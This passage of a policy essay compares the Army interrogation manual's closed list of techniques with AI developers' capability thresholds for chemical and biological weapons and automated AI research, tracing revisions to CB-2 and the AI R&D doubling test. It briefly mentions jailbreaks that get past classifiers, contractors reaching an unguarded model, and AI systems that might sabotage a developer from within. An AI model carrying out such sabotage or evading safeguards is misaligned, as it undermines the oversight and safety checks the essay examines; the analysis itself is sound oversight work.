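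Congress wrote the review requirement less carefully, setting an earliest date for the first review but no deadline. The Secretary of Defense must review the manual "[n]ot sooner than three years" after the law passed, and then every three years. A June 2015 draft in the Congressional Record (2015) had used the wording "[n]ot later than one year". The Department of Defense later announced that it had ordered the review, which it also described as required "no sooner than three years" after the law.

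Congress also loosened the rule for law enforcement. Under the June draft, the FBI and similar agencies could go outside the manual only with "non-coercive techniques" that involved no force, threats or promises. The final law exempts the FBI, the entire Department of Homeland Security and "other Federal law enforcement entities" from the list. An exemption makes sense for ordinary police interviews, which other legal rules govern. But the list may therefore not apply if the government assigns a prisoner's interrogation to an exempt agency. The torture statute and the ban on cruel treatment would still apply, but lawyers could still argue about whether the treatment was severe enough to violate them.

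### Separation, sleep and confinement

The hardest technique to defend is separation, described in Appendix M of the manual. An interrogator may keep a prisoner apart from other detainees to stop them from sharing advice on resisting questions and to "foster a feeling of futility". The Army acknowledges that this carries a higher risk than its standard techniques. Interrogators may use it only on particular "unlawful enemy combatants", never on prisoners of war, so legal status still matters despite the wording of the preface. A regional commander must approve the technique for his area, and a general or admiral must approve each use.

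Some of the limits are numerical:

- **Physical separation:** up to 30 days at first.
- **Goggles or a blindfold, with earmuffs:** up to 12 hours at first, and only if physical separation is not feasible.
- **Sleep:** the prisoner must be able to get four continuous hours in every 24.

Numbers like these are much easier to check than "severe". The sleep rule excludes the eleven days without sleep that the CIA proposed in 2002. But the general or admiral can extend either form of separation after a legal review, and the appendix does not cap the number of extensions. Its safeguards also don't limit how many nights in a row a prisoner may get only four hours of sleep, so an interrogator could obey the rule every day for a month and still leave the prisoner exhausted.

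The ban on sensory deprivation also uses words of degree. The Army defines sensory deprivation as a situation that causes "significant psychological distress" through a "prolonged absence, or significant reduction" of normal stimuli. A prisoner in goggles and earmuffs has lost most of his sight and hearing, so whether he is suffering sensory deprivation depends on what counts as "prolonged" and "significant". The Army simply states that separation is not sensory deprivation. In 2014 the UN Committee against Torture urged the United States to reconsider whether Appendix M was consistent with the Convention Against Torture, according to Just Security. Congress adopted the whole manual in section 1045, so Appendix M became part of the permitted list.

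Interrogators might also use prison conditions to get around the list. Marine Corps Times' *Army interrogation manual needs revisions to prevent torture, advocates warn* reported that in May 2021 the Center for Victims of Torture, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups asked the Biden administration to close this and other gaps. Scott Roehm of the Center cited a 2006 legal memo's argument that conditions of confinement were separate from interrogation methods. The CIA had kept prisoners in darkness, shackled them in isolation and played loud noise. At one of its sites in Afghanistan, a lack of heating probably contributed to a prisoner's death, and a senior CIA officer described the site itself as an enhanced interrogation technique.

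Congress partly addressed this problem by applying the list to "any treatment related to interrogation" as well as to techniques. That should cover a cell kept cold to make a prisoner talk, but an official could say the heating had failed, and an investigator would then have to prove the connection to interrogation. The groups also wanted the Army to ban more of the CIA's methods by name, including "rectal feeding". Human Rights First (2015) notes that the manual expressly prohibits only "most" of those methods. The closed list already rules out using the rest as interrogation techniques, but a named ban would help if officials called one of them medical care.

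### Who can change the list

The Secretary of Defense can revise the list without a vote in Congress, after consulting the Attorney General, the FBI director and the Director of National Intelligence. Section 1045 refers to the manual in effect in November 2015 "or any similar successor Army Field Manual", and Congress did not define "similar".

The Army had already used this freedom once, when it issued the 2006 manual less than nine months after the Detainee Treatment Act made the list binding on the military. The new manual added techniques that had not been on the list when Congress voted and, according to the rights groups, dropped some of the 1992 edition's explicit bans.

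A Secretary of Defense would have trouble adding waterboarding to the manual. Section 1045 requires the manual to be revised where necessary so that it complies with the law and its methods "do not involve the use or threat of force". Waterboarding is force on any ordinary reading. A Secretary could more easily defend smaller changes, such as raising the 30-day limit on separation to 60 days or reducing the sleep requirement to three hours, by arguing that the new manual was still similar to the old one.

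The rule was still law in 2026. PolicyRisk's *Limitation on interrogation techniques*, updated in April, summarizes it as limiting interrogators to the 2015 manual or a similar later version. The official U.S. Code page from March also still includes the text of Obama's executive order.

### Naming the permitted methods in advance

A closed list suits interrogation because the government chooses what to do to a prisoner and can describe most of the useful options beforehand. The Army had decades of experience to draw on. Congress expected the list to need updating, and asked a group of interrogation specialists from several agencies to report on the best methods that do not involve force. The group could recommend changes to the manual based on research it had commissioned.

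The list will sometimes exclude a harmless new method until the Army revises the manual. That is usually tolerable, because interrogators can use the listed techniques in the meantime. It would be much harder to list every military operation a President might need to order, or everything a general-purpose AI model might safely do. If the War Powers Resolution had allowed only operations that Congress had described in advance, a President might have had to wait for a vote before rescuing hostages in circumstances nobody had foreseen.

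## Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

A closed list is impractical for a general-purpose AI model, so Anthropic relies on capability thresholds, including CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic applied the predecessor of CB-1 cautiously in 2025. A year later it rewrote CB-2, and within weeks it had to assess a model that the old wording might have covered.

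### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had not applied to any earlier model, which it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Some of these safeguards make misuse harder. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen conversations and block answers that could help someone make a weapon, and testers search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the blocks. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any classifiers.

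Anthropic had concluded that it could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon, according to its *System card* (2025), but it had not concluded that the model could do so. Anthropic's tests included trials that measured uplift, probing by experts, virology problems and computational biology tasks.

The uncertainty was enough to trigger the safeguards because Anthropic's policy had, since October 2024, required "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". The company could not make that case with ambiguous test results. In 2002, government lawyers instead gave interrogators the benefit of the doubt. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the lack of any follow-up survey of the military trainees would have counted against waterboarding.

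The decision was also less disruptive for Anthropic than a finding of torture would have been for the CIA. Anthropic had to run classifiers and tighten its security, but it could still sell Opus 4, whereas the CIA would have had to stop waterboarding. The Opus 4 case is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would apply a threshold that required it to withhold a model.

### Fewer insiders to guard against

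On May 14, 2025, shortly before it released Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote on which thieves its ASL-3 security had to stop. The old footnote explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who were both highly skilled and working for a government. The new one excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders separately, so ASL-3 security no longer had to stop a skilled engineer stealing for money or an unskilled employee recruited by a foreign government.

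Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog of its policy. For weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any dangerous question, was more likely to cause this than theft. Because few employees could steal the model, Anthropic thought they did not significantly affect the risk. The same security standard applied to a threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic worried that AI systems might sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

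The argument about numbers is incomplete, because a single employee could steal the weights and post them online, where anyone could use the model without safeguards. The number of possible thieves affects how likely a theft is, but not how many people could use the stolen model. Anthropic may still have been right that jailbreaks were the more urgent problem, since anyone with an account can try one.

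Here Anthropic narrowed a safeguard rather than a threshold. It kept its cautious finding about Opus 4, but the security standard that followed from that finding now required protection against fewer people. The timing looks convenient, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it. But it also published and explained the change, so critics could dispute its reasons at once.

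Anthropic later discovered that its biological classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out "even CB-1 threat actors".

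Anthropic then had one of its models search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the test transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. The company thought it very unlikely that the lapse had increased real-world risk. But it also saw "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low.

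In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get unauthorized access to several models. For about two weeks, this included access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic closed the gap the day it learned of it. Anthropic had read its threshold strictly and the wording was not in dispute, but for eleven months that reading had no effect on tens of thousands of users.

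### The old and new wording of CB-2

Anthropic has changed its threshold for more advanced weapons at least twice. In March 2025, it concerned models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". By April 2026, the threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) no longer mentioned states and covered "threat actors" generally. Anthropic replaced the definition again in Version 3.3 on May 26, 2026, and kept the new text in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

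| Part of the definition | April 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 | Threshold is now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of help | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier | Harder to cross |
| Work covered | "create/obtain and deploy" weapons | "end-to-end" work, from design to deployment | Harder to cross |
| Novelty | Only in the threshold's title | "novel development" is part of the test | Harder to cross |
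| Rarity of the expertise | Not mentioned | Held by "a small number" of world-leading specialists, for example hundreds | Harder to cross |
| Harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19" | Easier to cross |
| Baseline | Not mentioned | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Easier to cross |
| Team | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "Well-resourced", for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Unclear |

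The change from helping to substituting matters most. A good research assistant can help a senior scientist a great deal without being able to do her job. A model as useful as that assistant could cross the threshold under the old wording, but it would have to replace the scientist to cross the new one.

The word "end-to-end" raises the requirement further. On a strict reading, a model that solved the hardest stage of the work but left the team stuck at an easier one would not qualify, though Anthropic softens this by listing the stages only "as relevant". Before May, a company lawyer who wanted to keep a model below CB-2 could have argued that help was not "significant" unless it covered every stage. Others could have disputed that argument, but the text now explicitly requires end-to-end help.

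The lower standard of harm is an improvement. Under the old wording, a model that helped a team cause a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which killed millions of people, would have stayed below CB-2, because the damage had to be "far beyond" that. A drafter who only wanted to avoid crossing the threshold would have had no reason to lower the standard.

Comparing new models with a world where the best AI models date from 2023 is also useful because it counts the whole improvement since then. If a developer instead compared each new model with good models already available, each would add only a little. The developer could then release a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, and truthfully report that none of them made much difference.

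The effect of the new team description depends on what the old one meant. A team with more money needs less help from a model, so changing "moderately resourced" to "well-resourced" should make the threshold easier to cross. But recent graduates, even of top programs, may know less than the experts backing the team in the old example. They would then need more help, which would make the threshold harder to cross. Anthropic may also have had the same sort of team in mind both times.

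The new definition is more specific, but assessors still have to decide what "functionally substitute" means. Suppose a model gives excellent technical advice most of the time but cannot detect its own errors. One assessor might say that it replaces a specialist, because specialists make mistakes too, while another might say that it doesn't, because knowing when to distrust an idea is what the team would have hired the specialist for.

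Anthropic did not change what happens when a model crosses CB-2. In both versions, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and share policy recommendations with governments. It calls for much stronger security at this point, but only as a recommendation for the industry. In March 2025, Anthropic had said the equivalent threshold would call for safeguards beyond ASL-3. The later rewrite of the policy had therefore made crossing CB-2 less burdensome, and so weakened the incentive to narrow its definition, before Anthropic changed that definition in May.

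### Clarification or narrowing

Anthropic called the new CB-2 wording a clarification, not a substantive revision, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The description comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report of test results that Anthropic published with the model on May 28, two days after the revision took effect. In the policy's changelog, however, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises our threshold" to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic had described its April edits there as "mostly clarificatory", but it did not repeat that assurance in the May entry.

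Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, objected to the new wording in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He wrote that the wording "narrows" the threshold to a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could contribute to a novel weapon. He accepted that replacing experts was a reasonable main scenario, but added, "I worry about looking only at that path."

A clarification should make the result easier to see without changing it in any case. CB-1 provides the clearest evidence that this revision did more than clarify. Before the revision, Anthropic used the words "significantly help" in both thresholds, and it still uses them in CB-1. It treats its recent models as having crossed CB-1 because they could help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and it has never required them to replace an expert in doing so. If "significantly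 help" means something less than replacement in CB-1, it is hard to see why the same words should have meant replacement in the next row of the same table.

Anthropic could answer that it had always understood CB-2 that way, because a novice and an expert team need different kinds of help. But then it had narrowed the threshold earlier, through an interpretation that readers of the policy could not have known about, and the revision only made that interpretation public. The change to the harm standard is even harder to call a "clarification", because nobody could have read "far beyond" COVID-19 to mean "comparable to" it.

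There is a good case for the new wording on its merits. Almost any capable model will save a well-funded team of biologists some time, just as a search engine or a better microscope would. If that counts as significant help, a model could cross CB-2 while changing very little about who can make a novel weapon. But the shortage of world-class specialists is a real barrier, because a group with money, equipment and bad intentions still has to recruit one of a few hundred people. A model that could do that person's work would remove the barrier for every such group at once.

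The current threshold's weakness is that some dangerous groups already have specialists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites an assessment by US intelligence agencies that several governments probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. Such a program may not need a substitute for its leading scientists. It could benefit more from a model that helped them work faster or avoid dead ends, even if the model couldn't replace them. The March 2025 threshold, which referred to "state programs", would have covered that kind of help, but the current one covers it only if the model can also replace the scientists.

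### Claude Mythos 5 under both definitions

In June 2026, weeks after the revision, Anthropic determined that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but fell below CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Under the April definition, that sentence would have been close to a finding that the model had crossed the threshold. "Significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean nearly the same thing, and a well-resourced group is at least as capable as the moderately resourced team in the old example. The remaining difference is that the April definition required the model to help with weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while Anthropic didn't specify in its statement about uplift how destructive the weapons would be.

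Whether the old definition covered Mythos 5 depends on that missing detail. The table compares the results for four imaginary models.

| What the model can do | Worst weapon involved | April 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help a team | Comparable to COVID-19 | Below CB-2 | Below CB-2 |
| Significantly help a team | Far worse than COVID-19 | Crosses CB-2 | Below CB-2 |
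| Replace a leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 | Below CB-2 | Crosses CB-2 |
| Replace a leading specialist | Far worse than COVID-19 | Crosses CB-2 | Crosses CB-2 |

By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 belongs in one of the top two rows. The revision made no difference if it belongs in the first, but if it belongs in the second, the model avoided a threshold it would have crossed under the old text. Models that cross CB-2 only because of the lower harm standard, as in the third row, may be rare. Nobody can measure in advance how many people an untested weapon would kill, and a model that could replace a specialist on one project could probably do so on a more ambitious one.

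The second row seems at least plausible for Mythos 5, and that is enough to say that the change in the kind of help narrowed the threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic again wrote in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that its models might provide significant uplift to "relevant" threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. If those are the actors CB-2 covers, the models may well have met the old requirement of significant help. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing how it would have judged Mythos 5 under the April text.

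None of this shows that Anthropic rewrote CB-2 to let Mythos 5 pass. Anthropic already had a very capable model, Mythos Preview, by April, which gave it reason to examine the wording closely. A company may not notice that a definition is poor until a model gets close to it. The ethics investigators distrusted Yoo's drafts of the 2002 opinion because every change raised the threshold for severe pain, whereas Anthropic's changes went in both directions. Anthropic also published a marked-up copy of the revision and listed the new definition among the changes in its *Risk Report* (2026), which a company trying to hide a lower standard of caution would be unlikely to do.

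Still, the changes that made CB-2 easier to cross, including the lower harm requirement, did not affect the result for Mythos 5. A model has to meet every part of the definition, and Mythos 5 did not meet the part about replacing specialists.

The burden of proof also changed, which may matter as much as the new definition for a model close to the threshold. In 2025 Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, and it applied the safeguards because it couldn't. Under the current policy, it commits to discussing whether it *believes* it has crossed a threshold. An assessor who thinks a model is probably just below CB-2 can honestly report that it has not crossed the threshold, but would struggle to show that it is far below, particularly after calling the judgment much less clear than before.

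### How strong the evidence was for Mythos 5.1

In the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". Outside reviewers who studied the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but they were much less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached that conclusion.

Most of the evidence came from red-teaming, in which people with and without expert knowledge try to get dangerous help from the model and then assess how useful it was. The model fell short on strategic judgment, expert-level original ideas and matching its confidence to the reliability of its advice. These abilities are sensible to test under the new definition because they separate a leading specialist from a well-read assistant. But the reviewers calculated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback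 on chemical weapons.

With so few people, the result depends heavily on whom Anthropic asked. If only one of three experts thinks a model could replace a specialist, the company can report that most experts found it below the threshold, but replacing one of the other two could reverse the majority. A small panel can still be right, especially if the model's failures are obvious, but it provides less assurance when Anthropic thinks the model is close to the threshold.

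The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which the model had to analyze and design biological sequences. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model could use tools for up to two hours, had access to a graphics processor, and could use up to one million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A million tokens cost $50 at the public price of Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, while the reviewers put a comparable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources.

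Models often do better on hard problems if they can use more tokens, so this test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. A real weapons program with millions of dollars would spend more than the $50 allowed in the test. The reviewers were not certain that the test had understated the model's abilities, and they asked Anthropic to raise the allowance or show how the score changed with it. Their concern resembles the one about the CIA's military trainees, because in both cases the evidence came from milder conditions than the ones that mattered.

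The reviewers objected most strongly to the lack of outside testing for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had given independent evaluators a nearly finished version of Mythos 5.1 to check for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but it disclosed no such check for these weapons. Publishing detailed results could help someone build a weapon, but Anthropic could share them privately. The reviewers suggested giving an outside assessor all the unpublished data and letting the assessor publish only a conclusion. They pointed to a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, on one of Anthropic's recent risk reports as an example to follow.

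Anthropic's oversight trust can also request an outside review of a risk report. According to a news report carried by Webull, the trust had not requested one for the August report by mid-August, even though Anthropic emphasized substantial uncertainty when it rated the risk from novel weapons as low.

The more the definition depends on expert judgment, the more it matters who the experts are. Readers of a system card rely on Anthropic's account much as OLC's lawyers relied on the CIA's, but Anthropic publishes enough about its methods for outsiders to find faults in them.

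### Safeguards for a model below the threshold

Anthropic took precautions in releasing Mythos 5 despite its finding on the model. It offers the same underlying model as Fable, which is public and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos, which is for vetted organizations. When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a biology question, the question went to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this affected a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

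Anthropic planned to do nearly the same thing if a model *did* cross CB-2, by applying ASL-3 protections to a wider set of uses. So the new definition seems to have made little difference in practice to how well protected the public version was. Mowshowitz expects this pattern from AI companies generally. He expects them to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't, and to change the threshold or find another way around it when a model technically crosses but seems harmless.

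He regards the second habit as a problem even when the company is right about the model. He argues that a company rushing to release a model will find reasons why its own rule should not count. He wants a much higher bar for changing a rule when a particular model is about to test it. He would still allow changes, since a company that could never relax a rule would avoid writing strict ones.

Voluntary safeguards are also easier to withdraw than required ones. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It wanted to refuse fewer harmless questions, and it continued to block work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. Most of the lifted blocks may have affected ordinary students and scientists, so the figure doesn't mean that Fable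 5 became 85 percent less safe. Refusing their questions can also hinder useful research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that researchers developed by studying snake venom.

Anthropic also said it remained cautious about the rest because skilled actors can disguise a dangerous task as normal research, so a classifier often cannot detect a person's intent from the question alone. This limitation supports blocking whole fields for the general public and opening them to people whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

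Because Mythos 5 was officially below CB-2, the policy's plan for CB-2 did not constrain Anthropic's decision about how much to relax its safeguards. The company could decide differently a month later without announcing that it had changed a determination. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces the obstacles to making a weapon. The April definition, "significantly help" an expert team, might have been useful as one of these levels, with "functionally substitute" above it. Mythos 5 would then have crossed a warning level, and Anthropic could have stated in advance which safeguards that required.

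Anthropic has kept the same arrangement for later models. It released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), it again put strong biology safeguards on the public model, Fable 5.2, and required organizations doing biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. A mistaken rule-out would do less harm while those safeguards stay in place, since a model that Anthropic wrongly judged to be below CB-2 would still refuse most of the dangerous requests. It would do more harm if someone stole the weights, because the stolen copy would come without the classifiers. Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its security did not need to hold against theft by a skilled or state-backed insider.

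## Thresholds for automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

CB-2 has no numerical threshold, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic changed its definition of that doubling three times between February and July 2026. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speedup. Both companies watch for this capability because a model that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner and leave less time to prepare.

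### From a junior researcher to a doubled pace

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes both levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached the upper level, AI R&D-5, if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, which is growth in the computing power behind the world's best model, adjusted for better methods.

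Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, the computing power used in training grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training contributed another factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35-fold a year. A model would cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration if one year brought two years of growth at that rate, which is 35 times 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

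This came close to an operational criterion, because the comparison period was fixed and anyone could redo the arithmetic. But the 3-fold figure was an informal estimate, and squaring the yearly rate magnifies any error in that estimate. If the true figure was 2-fold, the yearly rate was about 24-fold, and the threshold should have been about 550-fold.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
| --- | --- |
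| 2.1 and 2.2, March and May 2025 | Lower level: replacing an entry-level remote researcher. Upper level: two years of average 2018–2024 growth in one year |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, except that the pace must also be double the fastest sustained pace before AI helped significantly |

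### Ruling out the old threshold for Claude Opus 4.6

Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out both levels just by showing that a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once models could do such tasks, Anthropic had to judge whether they could do a junior researcher's whole job.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, but admitted that this took more subjective judgment than it wanted. The threshold is hard to test for because a researcher's job includes choosing problems, noticing when a result looks wrong and working on one project for months, and no short test covers all of that.

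One alternative is to ask the people who work with the model, but they can disagree. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, 4 of 18 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey in that report was weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and its questions were not detailed enough. It added that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

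Version 2.2 put the same burden of proof on Anthropic for AI research as for weapons, where that burden had led the company to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. A strict reader could therefore have treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed AI R&D-4. This would have made little practical difference, because crossing the threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already used, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it released Opus 4.5.

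Two weeks later Anthropic dropped the junior-researcher test, AI R&D-4, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and kept only the acceleration test for research. Sabotage has its own threshold, which is fairly easy to cross because it applies once serious sabotage by AI systems is "plausible". Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds, though it had just removed AI R&D-4, which was earlier but not easy to measure.

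### Doubling a rate that multiplies

Some readers of version 3.0 were unsure whether fitting two years of progress into one meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. The two can differ a lot. If researchers write code twice as fast but have the same number of chips for experiments, progress may speed up only slightly.

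Anthropic defined doubling as making two normal years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, computing power grows 3-fold in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 9-fold. Two years of progress in one would multiply that scale by 9 twice, making it grow 81-fold rather than 18-fold.

More generally, if normal growth multiplies the scale by *g* each year, doubling the rate multiplies the scale by *g*² each year. The speedup is the logarithm of actual growth divided by the logarithm of normal growth. With a 9-fold baseline, 18-fold growth is only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

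Anthropic explained version 3.1 as a response to the confusion about productivity, but the revision also changed the baseline. Version 3.0 compared progress with a historical period, whereas version 3.1 compared it with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Historical progress can be checked against records, but Anthropic can only estimate how fast its researchers would have worked in 2026 without AI. Anthropic wrote on its website that the revision did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

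### When AI keeps progress from slowing

In July, version 3.4 added a second baseline. Progress must now be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest extended rate that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions, measured over at least three generations of models.

The two versions give different results when progress would have slowed without AI. For example, good ideas might become harder to find, so that the effective scale of training would grow only 4-fold a year without AI. If automated researchers made up the shortfall, growth would stay at 16-fold, the fastest rate Anthropic saw before AI began to help.

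| Baseline | Growth needed in one year | Actual growth | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected rate without AI, 4-fold (versions 3.1 and 3.4) | 4 × 4 = 16-fold | 16-fold | Doubled |
| Fastest past rate, 16-fold (version 3.4 only) | 16 × 16 = 256-fold | 16-fold | Not doubled |

Version 3.1's doubling test is met, but version 3.4's is not, because version 3.4 requires both comparisons to show a doubling. If progress without AI would have continued at 16-fold, both versions would require 256-fold growth.

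Anthropic made this change deliberately. In the changelog, it says it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was still dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI. Its reason is that AI might only be continuing to offset the slowdown. Anthropic wants the threshold to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

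Anthropic also tightened the condition about future acceleration. Version 3.1 required only that a continuation of the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration", but Anthropic now requires that it "seems likely to lead" to greater acceleration. Almost any contribution by AI to AI research could lead to more acceleration, so the old condition excluded very little. Applying the new one requires a forecast, and two careful forecasters could disagree about it.

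The July revision narrowed the threshold by excluding a case that the April text covered. Anthropic's reason is still a good one, because if capabilities grow at the same rate as before, governments and safety researchers have as much time to react as they expected. But in the example, AI accounts for half of all progress, measured logarithmically. A company that depends on AI for half its progress may find it hard to check what its AI systems are doing, even if overall progress is no faster. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers part of that concern.

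The new baseline is also easier to check, because it uses past growth rather than an imagined world without AI. But someone has to decide which years count as free of significant AI help. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about 1.9 times as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Doubling the baseline therefore means reaching twice the earlier pace if the earlier period is the baseline, but 3.8 times that pace if the later period is.

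### When outsiders must review the evidence

Anthropic uses this threshold to define a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial ties to Anthropic, receive a nearly complete copy and publish their findings. Anthropic's commitments to delay development in some competitive situations also depend on the "highly capable" label.

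Anthropic defines a model as highly capable only "if we conclude" that it crosses the threshold, so if Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model falls short, the review that might catch the mistake is not required. OLC's opinions had a similar weakness, because an opinion approving a method also made it unlikely that a court would ever examine it.

The oversight trust can still request a review in that case, and Anthropic can invite reviewers itself. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to unpublished data and a private version of its August 2026 risk report before it had concluded that any model met the threshold.

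METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. With a 9-fold baseline, that would mean about 76-fold growth, while a doubling requires 81-fold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

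The public learned less about how close the result was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but omitted this uncertainty, so readers could not tell that Anthropic thought the sentence might be wrong. This is an example of selective facts, which METR noticed only because it could read both versions.

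The outside review was also limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern, especially for this subject. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind them.

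The August report also suggests that the example of 4-fold and 16-fold growth is close to Anthropic's real situation. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused a speedup in 2025, but thought its models had been key to sustaining it. Under version 3.4, that faster pace could count as the fastest past rate if it lasted three model generations, which would make the threshold harder to cross. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a week before the date the August report covers.

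### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. According to Zinner, it warned in an October 26 filing with the stock-market regulator that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. In a November 2 filing, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a November 10 filing, it declared the threshold met, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

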